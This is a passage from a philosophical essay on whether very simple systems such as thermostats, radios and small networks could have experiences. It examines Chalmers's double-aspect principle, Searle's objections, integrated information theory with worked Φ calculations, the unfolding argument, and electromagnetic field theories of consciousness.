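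Thinking and agency are harder to achieve with only a few units, but how hard depends on the standard. McCarthy and Dennett granted thermostats beliefs in a thin sense. A standard for thinking that language agents can meet must still exclude the thermostat for some reason other than its size. Dennett's imaginary upgrades to the thermostat suggest that the reason could be how richly a thinker's states are connected, since a state connected to many others could play few other roles. If consciousness requires thought of that kind, there is a principled reason to deny that the thermostat is conscious. But most people think a newborn can be in pain, and it isn't clear that a newborn has such thoughts.

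### Limiting a theory to people

A third response is to restrict the theory's scope. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, distinguishes two interpretations of the workspace theory. On the cautious interpretation, the theory explains only which mental states are conscious in healthy adults who can report them. On the ambitious one, entering a global workspace makes a representation conscious in general, and finding a broadcast mechanism in any system is evidence that the system is conscious.

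The cautious interpretation defeats the small network argument, because a theory about healthy adults implies nothing about five neurons. *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?*, a blog post on the criteria that Doerig and colleagues proposed, defends a version of this interpretation. It argues that workspace and higher-order theories are meant to explain why brain-like systems are conscious and were never supposed to stand alone. But a theory restricted in this way also implies nothing about thermostats or radios, so somebody who holds it can't use it to argue that a radio feels nothing. They would need a separate reason to think that only brain-like systems can be conscious, and an account of which similarities to brains matter.

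On the ambitious interpretation, we have to decide how much of the human network is necessary. In people, broadcast reaches systems for speech, planning, memory and understanding other minds. Birch asks whether a person who lost the use of speech would still have the right kind of network, and whether they would if they lost another system too. If any broadcast network is enough, very simple robots are conscious, but if the full human set is necessary, no other animal is. Birch sees no principled way to choose a point in between, because we would first need to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, and we were supposed to learn that from the theory.

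He calls the general problem the dilemma of demandingness. The evidence that a condition is sufficient for consciousness is strongest when the condition is demanding, because that evidence comes from adults who can describe what they experience. An easier condition covers more systems, but the evidence for it has to come from subjects who can't report, like the children Merker met. Only a very easy condition would cover a four-unit workspace, so the case for calling it conscious is weak, and human evidence gives only weak support for the claim that it isn't.

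### A thermostat that another could replace

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, proposes a condition that concerns a system's history more than its size. The proposal, causal liability theory, starts from the observation that a conscious creature has to live with the results of its own choices. It sets four requirements:

- **Continuity.** Each state of the process develops from earlier ones through an unbroken physical chain.
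- **Internal choice.** The process itself settles which of several possible things it does, though something outside may trigger the choice.
- **Self-consequence.** A choice changes the conditions under which the same process makes a later choice.
- **Inheritance.** The consequences stay within that particular causal history, so a duplicate can have the same information without being the continuation of the original.

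Khadangi claims that a process meeting all four requirements is a candidate for having experiences, and conjectures that meeting them is both necessary and sufficient for minimal experience. The paper's experiments on language models test only whether researchers can measure the causal patterns, and Khadangi says they are not evidence of experience. Khadangi also concedes that a system might meet all four requirements and feel nothing, which would make the conjecture false.

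A thermostat changes the temperature it will later detect, but Khadangi doesn't think this is enough for experience. Its switching need not change the mechanism that controls what it does later, and an equivalent unit could replace it without interrupting any accumulated history. A bacterium or a simple controller that learns might meet the criteria, and Khadangi accepts that it would then have a minimal experience. Like Albantakis, Khadangi won't add a complexity threshold just to exclude simple systems, and would need independent evidence for one.

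The thermostat's one bit of memory is a problem for this exclusion, which otherwise looks principled. Because of that bit, the thermostat's earlier switching helps determine when it switches next, and Khadangi allows the effects of a choice to be temporary. Replacing the unit halfway through a cycle might also lose the bit, which would make the heater go off early.

Khadangi can't exclude the thermostat just because an equivalent one would soon do the same job. A perfect duplicate of a person would also do that person's job, and Khadangi insists that the possibility of a copy doesn't count against a subject. So the exclusion has to depend on how little the thermostat accumulates, but without a threshold, even one bit may be enough. A learning thermostat is harder to exclude. If it heats the house at 6.30 on a holiday, somebody may turn it down, which changes the schedule it uses for its next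 decision. A new replacement would have none of that history.

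## The argument that even a thermostat might have a simple experience

Herzog, Doerig and their colleagues consider it a weakness in a theory to imply that a few neurons are conscious. David Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat might be conscious. He raised the question, half in jest, in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd had looked for the simplest processing that could underlie experience in small artificial neural networks such as NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. Chalmers asked why the search should stop at such networks. A thermostat also transforms an input into an output, and it distinguishes hot from cold much as NETtalk distinguishes one speech sound from another.

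Chalmers thought this showed either that Lloyd had found something deep or that his reasoning had gone badly wrong, and he suspected a bit of both. The deep part was how hard it is to say what kind of processing is needed for experience. The ability to report can't be necessary, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they can't report. Thinking about one's own mental states probably isn't necessary either, since people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about doing so. Complexity matters only for what it allows a system to do, and nobody has established what a system must do to have experiences. To Chalmers, the most essential features of processes such as colour vision seemed to be that they make distinctions and let the whole system use the results to control behaviour, which a very simple system might also do.

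Lloyd conceded that NETtalk had no experiences and was only a model of experience. Chalmers found it even harder to believe that NETtalk was a model of experience than that it was conscious, because a model is supposed to explain something. A network can explain how a system tells two sounds apart, but not why doing so should feel like anything, and adding more units wouldn't help.

### Information with two aspects

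Chalmers developed the idea in *Toward a Theory of Consciousness*, part of his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He adapted his sense of "information" from the mathematician Claude Shannon. In this sense, a system carries information if it is in one of several possible states, whether or not that state is about anything. To decide which physical differences count as different states, he used Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is "a difference that makes a difference". A light switch can rest at countless positions, but if the light is on at all the higher ones and off at all the lower ones, the switch has only two states that differ in their effect on the light.

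Chalmers's thermostat controls both heating and cooling, so it has three states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. On Shannon's measure, one of *n* possible states carries log₂ *n* bits, so each of these three carries about 1.6 bits. A thermostat that only switches a heater on and off has two states, each carrying one bit.

Experiences differ in structured ways. Colours vary along three dimensions, and orange looks more like red than like green. The brain must have states that vary in the same three ways, because people can compare colours and report the results. Chalmers suggested that this match reflects a basic law that information has both a physical aspect and an experienced one. The cautious version of this double-aspect principle holds that every experience corresponds to information in the brain and that at least some physical information has a corresponding experience,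 while the unrestricted version holds that all physical information does.

If the unrestricted version is true, the thermostat has three experiences, one for each state. Chalmers compared them to seeing only black, only white or only grey. He added that even these visual experiences were too rich a comparison, because a visual field has a spatial layout and the thermostat's states have no structure beyond being different from each other.

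Chalmers had another reason for choosing information as the link. A system might be able to tell red from green without having access to wavelengths of light or to its own neurons. If asked how the two colours differ, it could only answer that they are just different, which is roughly what people say about their own experiences. Chalmers reasoned that if information states explain why people say such things, they may also be the basis of the experiences themselves. This supports linking experience with information in systems that make judgements about their own states. It gives much less support for extending the principle to a thermostat, which makes no such judgements.

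Chalmers's account is functional because the principle depends only on the effects of a system's states. It is an unusual functional account because he is a dualist. He thinks that experience is a nonphysical feature of the world and that laws of nature connect it with what physical systems do.

### From people down to thermostats

The case for taking a conscious thermostat seriously can be set out in six steps:

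1. People have complex experiences, and dogs and mice very probably have simpler ones.
2. Perception becomes simpler through lizards and fish to slugs. If experience stopped somewhere on the way, either it would vanish abruptly while perception was still fairly complex, or it would fade much faster than perception did. Neither seems likely.
3. The natural place for the simplest experience is therefore a system with the simplest kind of perception, such as a thermostat, which makes one or two distinctions that guide what it does.
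4. Any earlier cut-off would be arbitrary. It would be odd if a system with *n* elements had no experience and one with *n* + 1 elements did.
5. Nobody has named an ingredient that thermostats lack and that experience obviously requires.
6. If experience is a fundamental property, it is probably widespread, as the other fundamental properties we know of are.

Chalmers concluded only that it is not unreasonable to think that a thermostat has experiences.

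The jump from slugs to thermostats skips most of the abilities that matter in theories of executive function. Perception may get simpler gradually, but other abilities disappear altogether. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has far fewer neurons than a slug, loses its preference for a particular temperature when it is hungry, whereas a thermostat has no needs that could change its goal. So someone who thinks slugs have experiences has a reason not to conclude that thermostats do too. Chalmers asks for something that is *obviously* required for experience. Flexible choice among needs doesn't meet that standard, but it could still be required, just as fire requires oxygen even though people didn't find this obvious.

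The fourth step is also open to question, because sudden thresholds are common in nature. A lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction only if it reaches a critical mass. Physicists explain this by how many neutrons escape through the surface, so they don't need a special law about that mass. Chalmers could reply that nothing more basic could explain a threshold in a fundamental property. But in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his 1997 reply to 26 commentaries, he allowed that several simple laws might combine so that experience arises only in certain complex systems.

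We could also avoid a sharp cut-off by saying that some systems are borderline cases. Perhaps no particular ability separates conscious systems from unconscious ones, just as no particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Chalmers finds this implausible, because it seems that either there is something it is like to be a system or there isn't. He adds that this objection is strongest for someone who thinks that facts about experience don't reduce to more basic facts. Dennett, who thinks there is nothing to consciousness beyond what the brain does, can accept borderline cases of consciousness just as he accepted borderline cases of belief. The sixth step also assumes that experience is fundamental, so for anyone who rejects that assumption, most of the argument's force comes from the comparison with animals.

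### Rocks, compact discs and proto-experience

Chalmers warned that the ideas in this chapter were the most likely in his book to be entirely wrong. He didn't think that a thermostat could be intelligent or aware of itself, and imagined at most a "flash" of experience without any thought. He also didn't know whether a thermostat would have experiences while it stayed in one state, or only while it was changing. He suspected that experience requires some activity, in which case a thermostat would have none during the long periods when its state doesn't change.

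If thermostats have experiences because they carry information, then experience is probably everywhere, because information in this sense exists wherever one thing affects another. Even a rock carries it, since the rock expands in the sun and contracts at night. But Chalmers preferred not to call the rock conscious. It may contain many systems that have experiences, but those experiences don't belong to the rock, just as his don't belong to his office. A thermostat has one obvious set of states, the ones that control heating and cooling, so it makes more sense to attribute experiences to the thermostat itself.

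He thought that if a compact-disc player had an experience, it would probably be only a "flat" structure of bits. A player processes far more information than a thermostat, but it has nothing like the coherent picture of the world that evolution has given animals. The same reasoning suggests that a radio wouldn't hear music, because the voltage that drives its loudspeaker has a single value at each moment, with no separate states for the melody, the instruments or the words.

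Chalmers also considered whether simple systems might have only proto-experience, an unfamiliar property that is not itself experience but makes up experience in more complex systems. This would let experience appear gradually. It would also mean that a thermostat has no experience, since there is nothing it is like to have such a property.

Chalmers was much more confident of dualism than of panpsychism, and he was just as cautious later. In 1997 he said the double-aspect principle was more likely than not to be wrong. In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) presented an argument for panpsychism and then countered it with the rival view that the basic constituents of matter have only proto-experience. He said he was not confident that panpsychism was true or that it was false. By then his argument was mainly about fundamental physical entities and did not depend on what thermostats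 do.

### Availability for global control

The idea of a conscious thermostat bothered Chalmers less than the number of experiences that the unrestricted principle allows. If a thermostat's coil also moves a needle on a dial, the coil has three states defined by its effect on heating and cooling, and a continuous range of states defined by its effect on the needle. The thermostat might then have two sets of experiences. A brain's causes and effects can be divided up in vastly more ways, so each person's head might contain many slightly different subjects.

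One remedy is to restrict the principle to information that a system uses in a particular way. Chalmers had already proposed that a person's experience best matches the information that is directly available for global control. This is close to the global availability at the centre of Baars's and Dehaene's workspace theories, so Chalmers largely agrees with them about which information in a person is conscious.

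He doubted that this condition could appear in a basic law of nature. He called it "too vague and high-level" and noted that we can apply it only after picking out a person or a brain whose behaviour the information controls. Whether a thermostat meets the condition depends on what "globally available" means. Chalmers's commentary on Lloyd counted information as globally available if it can affect everything a system does, and a thermostat meets that standard because all it does is control heating and cooling. It does not meet the stricter standard of the workspace theories, which require the information to be available to many different processes.

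Chalmers considered the more precise idea that information is conscious only when a system amplifies it, so that it comes to make a large difference. Thermostats and radios would easily meet this standard, since a tiny movement of a coil can start a boiler and a radio consists largely of amplifiers. But he noted that plenty of amplified information does not seem to be conscious. He also wondered whether only certain "active" or "natural" kinds of causation count. He guessed that there may well be some restriction on which information is conscious, and that thermostats might satisfy it anyway.

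Defenders of executive function can reply that their condition needn't be part of a basic law. Chalmers made a similar point about his principle that systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences. He said in 1997 that a fundamental law about complex organisation would be as odd as one about telephones, but that his principle could follow from simpler laws. A condition on global control could also follow from simpler laws, and it could be useful even if it is vague and no one yet knows why it holds.

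This answers the complaint about vagueness, but the evidence for the rule comes from people, so it doesn't show how far the rule extends. If the deeper law connects experience with information in general, global control would only determine which information belongs to a *person's* experience, and thermostats could still have experiences of their own. To rule this out, one has to show that experience depends on global control itself, or on something else that thermostats lack.

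### Searle's objections

Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, reviewed Chalmers's book and called panpsychism the most absurd of its conclusions. He thinks biology already provides the missing ingredient. In 1980 he had credited brains with special causal powers, and he now argued that anything else that causes consciousness must have at least the minimum powers that brains need to cause it. He compared this to a diesel engine, which can differ in design from a petrol engine but needs at least as much power to drive a car as fast. He wrote that the thermostat on his wall doesn't have enough structure to be even a remote candidate for consciousness.

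He also argued that thermostats share no single structure, because the word "thermostat" describes a use. A metal strip, a column of mercury, or a person who watches a thermometer and turns the furnace on and off can all do the job. The person is conscious, but not because they do a thermostat's job.

Chalmers replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books (1997). He said it was true but trivial that a conscious system needs the power to produce consciousness, and that Searle had merely asserted that thermostats lack the necessary structure. If anyone knew what structure that was, "the mind-body problem would be half-solved". He also denied endorsing panpsychism, saying he had explored it but remained agnostic. Searle found this denial astonishing, since Chalmers's book described a thermostat's experiences at some length. But Searle's summary of the double-aspect principle left out the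 words "at least some", and only the unrestricted version implies that everything has experiences.

Searle's best evidence is that general anaesthetics and blows to the head can remove consciousness by interfering with the brain. This shows that human consciousness depends on particular brain processes, but not whether those processes matter because they are biological, because they make information globally available, or for some other reason. Chalmers is right that this evidence doesn't rule out conscious thermostats, but that is not a reason to believe thermostats are conscious.

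In his reply to the letter, Searle added that information exists only relative to observers. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age only for somebody who can interpret them. This objection doesn't apply well to Chalmers's thin sense of information, since the coil would start the heater even if nobody had ever heard of thermostats. But it is a problem for Chalmers's distinction between thermostats and rocks, because we seem to count heating and cooling as the thermostat's states, and ignore the coil's other effects, partly because of what people use the device for.

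### Whether small experiences add up

Panpsychists needn't believe that thermostats are conscious. Philip Goff and Galen Strawson, two prominent panpsychists, think that the basic constituents of matter have experiences, but they don't conclude that every object made of them does. A thermostat might be like a football crowd, in which each person has experiences but the crowd itself has none.

But people consist of the same kinds of particles as thermostats, so a panpsychist has to explain how tiny experiences could make up a person's experience, which philosophers call the combination problem. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers traces its most influential statement to the psychologist William James. James imagined twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence to think of. However close together the men stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

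Chalmers turned James's point into an argument. We can conceive of any group of subjects existing, with all their experiences, without any other subject existing. If whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, then the existence of conscious particles never guarantees that a conscious person exists. Many panpsychists find it awkward to reject the step from conceivable to possible, because they used the same step to reject physicalism. They argued that we can conceive of a world physically identical to ours but without any experience.

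A related difficulty is that physics has only a handful of basic properties, which seem too few to produce every colour, sound and smell. A thermostat with three simple states would need much less variety, but it would still need a subject to experience them.

Goff thinks the central difficulty is how subjects could sum. He has suggested that a relation called "phenomenal bonding" unites smaller subjects into larger ones, but *Against Phenomenal Bonding* argues that this does not answer the argument. Even if bonding occurs, a panpsychist must say which particles bond. If all particles bond with all others, the thermostat is a subject, and so is the thermostat together with the nearest curtain. If only the particles in brains bond, something about brains must explain why, and executive function is one candidate. Integrated information theory offers another rule. Some of its supporters, also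 replying to Searle in The New York Review of Books, objected to "certain kinds of panpsychism" and denied that the United States has a single consciousness in addition to those of its people.

Other panpsychists deny that large subjects consist of small ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* explains, if human and animal subjects are fundamental, there is no obvious need to build them out of others. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Goff defends a mixed view, on which subjects are new but the character of their experiences is not. We would still need to know whether a new subject appears when someone assembles a thermostat.

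Chalmers's own argument about thermostats can avoid the combination problem, because it connects experience directly with the states of the whole device instead of building it from the experiences of atoms. But as he pointed out in 1997, if large-scale experiences don't consist of whatever produces effects in physics, they seem to have no effects themselves. The coil and the contact explain all of a thermostat's switching, so an experience would not change how it behaves.

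### Experience that no report could reveal

People process a great deal of information unconsciously, which looks like evidence against the unrestricted principle. In dreamless sleep, the brainstem still adjusts breathing to keep carbon dioxide in the blood within limits, much as a thermostat controls temperature, and sleepers report no experience of it. Chalmers answers that the breathing system might have experiences that belong to a different subject, so the sleeper would be unaware of them. This reply makes the principle consistent with the evidence, but it also means no report from the sleeper could count against the principle.

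Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), argue that science can't study experience if, as theories like Lamme's hold, it can occur without functions such as attention, memory and decision-making. They imagine a perfect experiment in which surgeons cut all the connections from a patient's colour areas to the rest of the brain but leave activity inside those areas unchanged. The patient looks at a red apple, recognises it by its shape, and says that it has no colour. The patient doesn't feel excited by the red either, because that would require the colour areas to affect the rest of the brain. Lamme's theory implies that an experience of red still occurs. Cohen and Dennett argue that if the patient's sincere denial doesn't count against this, nothing could.

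They also consider whether the isolated colour area might have the experience by itself. Connecting it to a loudspeaker would not produce a report, because the area can't choose what to report or how to describe it. Connecting it to systems that can might well produce reports of red, but then the area would no longer be isolated. Similarly, the announcements of a talking thermostat, like the one Cleeremans imagined, are no evidence that it has experiences.

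But the imaginary patient doesn't prove that the isolated area has no experience. The denial comes from parts of the brain that the surgeons have cut off from the colour areas, so the patient would say the same thing whether or not there was an experience of red. Cohen and Dennett's argument that there is none depends on their view that consciousness consists of functions such as attention and memory, and the experiment can't confirm either that view or Lamme's. A claim can also be true even if nobody can test it directly.

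The objection also doesn't quite fit Chalmers's principle, which ties experience to states that have effects, because a thermostat's states control a heater. If the principle is restricted to global control, it even implies that the patient is right to deny seeing red. The objection applies mainly to the unrestricted version, which attributes experiences to subjects that could never report them.

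The remaining way to support such a claim is indirect. Chalmers suggested in 1997 that if a theory explained our own experiences well enough, it might justify attributing experience, or proto-experience, to simple things. Albantakis defends integrated information theory in the same way. Chalmers said the theory would have to derive a precise description of a system's experiences from the physical facts about it, and get the familiar cases right. He conceded that no theory could yet do this, even for people.

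## What theories based on physical structure, fields or life say about devices

Integrated information theory is the most detailed attempt at the kind of theory Chalmers wanted. Tononi and his colleagues start from five features they think every experience has: it exists for its own subject, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has structure. They then look for physical systems with corresponding features. To count as a single whole, a system has to constrain its own past and future states in a way that its parts separately do not. Integrated information, or Φ, measures how far it does so. (Recent papers call this quantity φₛ and use Φ for a larger structure calculated from it.) According to the theory, a system with no integrated information has no experience, even if it behaves intelligently.

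Other physical accounts tie experience to electromagnetic fields or to living material.

### Cutting a two-unit system

Suppose a sensor and a switch can each be on or off, and both are now on. In a one-way chain, the switch copies the sensor's last state, while the sensor responds only to the outside world. In a mutual pair, each unit copies the other.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, measure how far such a system is a whole by cutting the connections between its parts, including cuts in one direction only. Random input replaces whatever signal the cut blocks. The loss is

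probability of the next state × log₂ (that probability ÷ its probability after the cut).

If the sensor is on and the switch copies it perfectly, the switch is certain to be on at the next step. Cutting the connection between them lowers that probability to 50%, so the loss is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or one bit.

| Connection cut | Loss in the one-way chain | Loss in the mutual pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |
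| Switch to sensor | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The second cut makes no difference to the chain because no signal travels from the switch to the sensor. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that a system is reducible if even one partition makes no difference, so the chain's Φ is zero. A one-way chain of a million units would also have a Φ of zero. Every cut makes a difference to the mutual pair, and the same is true when Marshall and colleagues repeat the calculation for the pair's past states, so its Φ is above zero.

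*Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) describes a different version of Φ, which researchers can apply to recorded data. It measures the information lost by treating a system as two separate halves, and it can be negative if the halves mostly duplicate each other.

A later revision changes the answer for the mutual pair. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if it has more than one possible next state. They measure this as −log₂ of the probability of the next state, and Φ can't exceed that value. If two units copy each other perfectly, the probability is 1, so the new measure and Φ are both zero. If each unit copies the other correctly 90% of the time, the probability that both stay on is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the new measure is 0.30 bits.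 Cutting one connection reduces the probability to 0.45, a loss of 0.69 bits. Φ is the smaller of these two values, 0.30 bits.

So on the 2025 version, a perfectly reliable pair has no experience and a slightly unreliable one has a little. This distinction matters less for real devices, because contacts stick, temperatures fluctuate and circuits are noisy.

### The loops in the thermostat and the radio

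Tononi's example of a very simple system was a photodiode, a component that responds to light. In 2008 he wrote that even a photodiode with two states had exactly one bit of consciousness. By 2014 the theory required feedback, and *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a "minimally conscious" photodiode with two parts, a detector and a "predictor". The detector can receive two inputs from outside light and one from the predictor, and it turns on when it receives at least two of the three. The predictor turns on if the detector was on a moment ago. The detector then needs only one outside input, so recent light makes it more sensitive.

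A mechanical thermostat has the same structure because it has one bit of memory. At 18°C the cold alone keeps the heater on, but at 20.0°C the heater stays on only if it was already on. The coil and the magnet affect each other, so integrated information theory may imply that the thermostat has a minimal experience.

In this simplified model, any experiences the thermostat had would occur only while the room was between its two temperature limits. Marshall and colleagues treat everything outside a system as fixed in its current state. At 18°C, the contact stays shut whatever the magnet does, so removing the magnet's influence changes nothing and Φ is zero. At 20.0°C, the magnet determines whether the contact is open or shut, and Φ can be above zero.

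The loop through the room's air makes no difference to the thermostat's own Φ, because the calculation holds the room's temperature fixed. If the heater and the air were counted as parts of the system, the coil, heater and air would affect one another in a ring, and the ring's Φ could be above zero. But under the theory, where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ has experiences. If the ring's Φ were higher than that of the coil and magnet, the heated room would have the experience and the thermostat would have none.

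The radio's automatic gain control is a loop inside the device, so the measuring circuit and the amplifier it adjusts might together have a Φ above zero. The radio as a whole has a Φ of zero because some of its parts, such as the station display, receive signals and send none back. Any experience would belong to the small gain-control circuit, and there is no reason to think it would be anything like hearing music.

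Nobody can confirm these results by calculating Φ for a real thermostat or radio. Albantakis acknowledges that exact calculations are possible only for very small networks, because the number of states, subsystems and partitions grows exponentially. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and can be divided into two or more groups in 115,974 ways, before choosing the direction of each cut. A chip in a radio can contain millions of transistors. The result also depends on what counts as a unit (an atom, a transistor or a whole circuit) and on how long each step lasts. The theory requires the choice that gives the highest Φ, and finding it would mean calculating Φ for every option.

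### Grids that do nothing

Albantakis defends integrated information theory partly by pointing to what it explains about people. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience, which is hard to explain with a theory based on the number of neurons. Integrated information theory explains it by the cerebellum's structure, which consists of separate modules with mostly one-way connections.

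In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that the theory also attributes huge amounts of consciousness to the wrong things. A system that only applies a simple fixed calculation, such as one for correcting errors in data, can have a higher Φ than a human brain if it is large enough and its parts are well connected. Car radios do a little error correction too, using the ten check bits that come with every 16 bits of Radio Data System data.

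A simpler example from the same exchange is a flat grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Cutting a square grid down the middle breaks as many links as the grid has rows. A grid with 1,000 rows therefore loses far more from this cut than one with ten, and Φ can keep growing with the size of the grid, even if all the gates stay in the same state.

Tononi accepted that a large grid would be conscious. He suggested that Aaronson stare at a blank wall. The wall looks spread out in space even though nothing on it moves or changes, and Tononi thinks this is what the activity of a grid feels like. Parts of the visual cortex are laid out roughly as grids, and Albantakis describes later work that derives several features of experienced space from the structure of grids. Tononi also thought that intuitions about what can be conscious shouldn't outweigh a theory that explains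 the evidence from brains.

Aaronson replied that people learn what "conscious" means from clear cases, and that a theory on which a grid is more conscious than a person no longer describes the same thing. This is like Searle's objection to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, but it is stronger here because Tononi's theory ranks the grid above us. The blank wall doesn't settle the matter, because every grid that anybody has experienced from inside was part of a working human brain. The wall may show why space looks as it does to people without showing that a grid by itself sees anything.

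### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues raised a different problem in 2019. Any network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without feedback that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, at least for a limited time. The unfolded network has a new layer of units for every step instead of using the same units again.

A thermostat can be unfolded in a similar way. Suppose two thermostats read the temperature once a minute. The first uses a feedback loop to store whether the temperature last crossed the upper or lower limit. The second passes its readings along a line of 180 memory cells, which hold the last three hours of temperatures, and calculates from them which limit was crossed last. Nothing in the second thermostat sends a signal back, so its Φ is zero. As long as the temperature crosses a limit at least once every three hours, both thermostats switch the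 heater at the same times.

The argument applies this to people:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people do, including what they say about their experiences.
2. An unfolded copy of a person's brain would do and say the same things.
3. So no experiment of this kind could show that the original has experiences and the copy lacks them.
4. Integrated information theory implies exactly that difference. It is therefore either false or beyond the reach of science.

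*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes an even closer match between two circuits. It starts with a circuit of three logic gates that has feedback and a Φ above zero, and constructs a circuit without feedback whose Φ is zero. The second circuit goes through the same sequence of internal states as the first, except for how the states are labelled. If the first circuit has an experience that the second lacks, that experience makes no difference to what it computes.

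One answer is that the first premise is too narrow. Tsuchiya and colleagues argued in 2020 that scientists can also use anatomy, recordings of brain activity and their own experience, and that the argument assumes only inputs and outputs matter. Unfolded brains are also impractical, because with one layer per millisecond, a copy lasting one second would need 1,000 units for every neuron. A theory that did well on ordinary brains could then be the best guide to strange ones, and Albantakis proposes judging unfamiliar systems this way.

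These answers save the theory from refutation, but they don't help anyone test what it implies about thermostats, because the two thermostats above behave identically and neither can report anything. The unfolding argument also affects other theories. Lamme's theory requires feedback too, and an unfolded copy of a global workspace would lack any single store that keeps its contents active. Someone who thinks only outward behaviour matters can avoid the problem, but few defenders of functional accounts believe that.

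### Fields in the brain and in the radio

Electromagnetic field theories identify experience with the fields that active neurons produce. *The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* (2025) assesses 21 of them. Radios are an obvious test case because they respond to fields that carry speech and music.

McFadden (2002), in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, holds that consciousness is the part of the brain's electromagnetic field that influences motor neurons, either directly or through memories that a person might later report. When many neurons fire together, their fields add up and slightly change the voltage across the membranes of other neurons. The change is at most about a thousandth of a volt, so it makes a difference only in neurons that are already about to fire, which McFadden estimates are fewer than one in a hundred. Most of the information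 in the field therefore never reaches the motor system, which he thinks is why people are unconscious of most of what their brains do.

McFadden favors fields because they seem to explain how a person can experience a whole scene at once. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) points out that a logic gate combines its inputs only over time. By the time the output appears, the inputs may have changed, so no single physical state contains all the information. A field combines information from many sources at the same place and moment. He illustrates this with a television broadcast, which a thousand people can pick up on their phones in a thousand places. If combining information in this way makes a field suitable for consciousness, McFadden needs another reason to deny that broadcasts are conscious.

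That reason can't be influence on outputs, because the waves that reach a radio's aerial end up moving its loudspeaker. On a page of his website with the same title as the 2002 paper, McFadden says that the brain both transmits and receives its own signals, in a feedback loop. A car radio receives a field from somebody else's transmitter, but it also produces its own fields. In many radios, a pair of coils passes the programme from one stage to the next through a magnetic field.

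McFadden's theory excludes the radio because it produces no thoughts of its own, a reason that concerns what the radio does more than the physics of its fields. In 2002 he wrote that broadcast fields can convey only the information encoded in them, whereas the brain's field can communicate complex concepts that it has generated itself, such as "self". In 2020, discussing a toaster, he wrote that a conscious field must at least be complex enough to encode complex computations and be able to transfer thoughts to another conscious being. A radio broadcasting a talk does transfer thoughts, but they are the speaker's. Newborns would also struggle to meet these conditions because they have few thoughts to transfer, and McFadden leaves open whether conscious fields influence behaviour in other animals.

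He also uses "consciousness" more narrowly than most philosophers do, to mean awareness that can communicate. His word for experience is "awareness". In a 2002 paper he claimed that all information has an aspect of awareness, and that any system that encodes complex information in fields may have "field awareness", even if it can't report it. By that standard a television signal might have experiences, since it can encode a face. Yet in the same paper he called it meaningless to ask whether broadcast signals are aware. In 2020 he denied that his theory leads to panpsychism about toasters, but repeated that awareness belongs to any field complex enough to represent real objects. His theory clearly implies that broadcasts are not conscious in his sense, but it is much less clear whether they have experiences.

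Researchers at the University of Sussex used artificial selection to develop a chip that could tell two tones apart. After about 5,000 generations, the chip did this with only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wires connecting them to the rest, but the chip stopped working properly without them. McFadden thinks they contributed through electromagnetic fields, and that this may be a first step towards a conscious machine. The small network argument applies here too. If influence through a field were sufficient for consciousness, a chip that only distinguishes two tones would already be conscious.

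Pockett (2000), in *The Nature of Consciousness*, proposes that experiences are identical with certain patterns in the electromagnetic field, whatever produces those patterns. She suggests that an engineer with the right hardware could create an experience of middle C in the corner of a room, with no brain there. She rejects panpsychism and holds that only some parts of the field are conscious, just as only some parts of a cloth with red spots are red.

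Pockett says that radio waves have nothing to do with consciousness, and her first reason is their frequency. She lists radio waves at 10,000 to 100 billion cycles per second and consciousness at 0 to 100. An FM station at 98 MHz, or 98 million cycles per second, is far outside the second range. This limit is not firm, because later in the book she speculates that the relevant brain signals might turn out to be closer to microwave frequencies. It also excludes only the incoming wave. When the radio plays a bass note at 50 cycles per second, the current in its loudspeaker produces a field in the middle of Pockett's range for consciousness, and so does mains wiring.

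The radio's own fields fail a different condition, which concerns their shape. Pockett (2017), in *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process*, requires a minimum field strength, which she and colleagues estimated by comparing recordings from waking and unconscious brains. The brain's large slow waves in dreamless sleep are also strong enough, so she requires a particular spatial pattern as well. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, had proposed that a conscious field has the layered shape that sensory cortex produces, with a negative region at the surface and two positive regions beneath it. She based this on areas of cortex that start movements, which lack one of the six layers found in sensory areas, and argued that people aren't conscious of starting movements. She acknowledged in 2017 that recordings from the hearing areas of awake monkeys matched the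 proposed shape only in part. There is no reason to expect a loudspeaker coil or the magnet in a thermostat to produce such a shape.

Unlike McFadden, Pockett doesn't require a conscious field to cause behaviour. She calculates that these fields fade within a few millimetres, before they reach the neurons that drive most movements, and concludes that consciousness doesn't directly cause voluntary actions. McFadden answers that groups of neurons firing together can relay the pattern across the brain. If the fields do fade that quickly but consciousness does directly cause voluntary actions, that would count against Pockett's theory. Her layered pattern is also based on the mammalian cortex, so it might exclude octopuses as well as radios.

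### Regulating a room and staying alive

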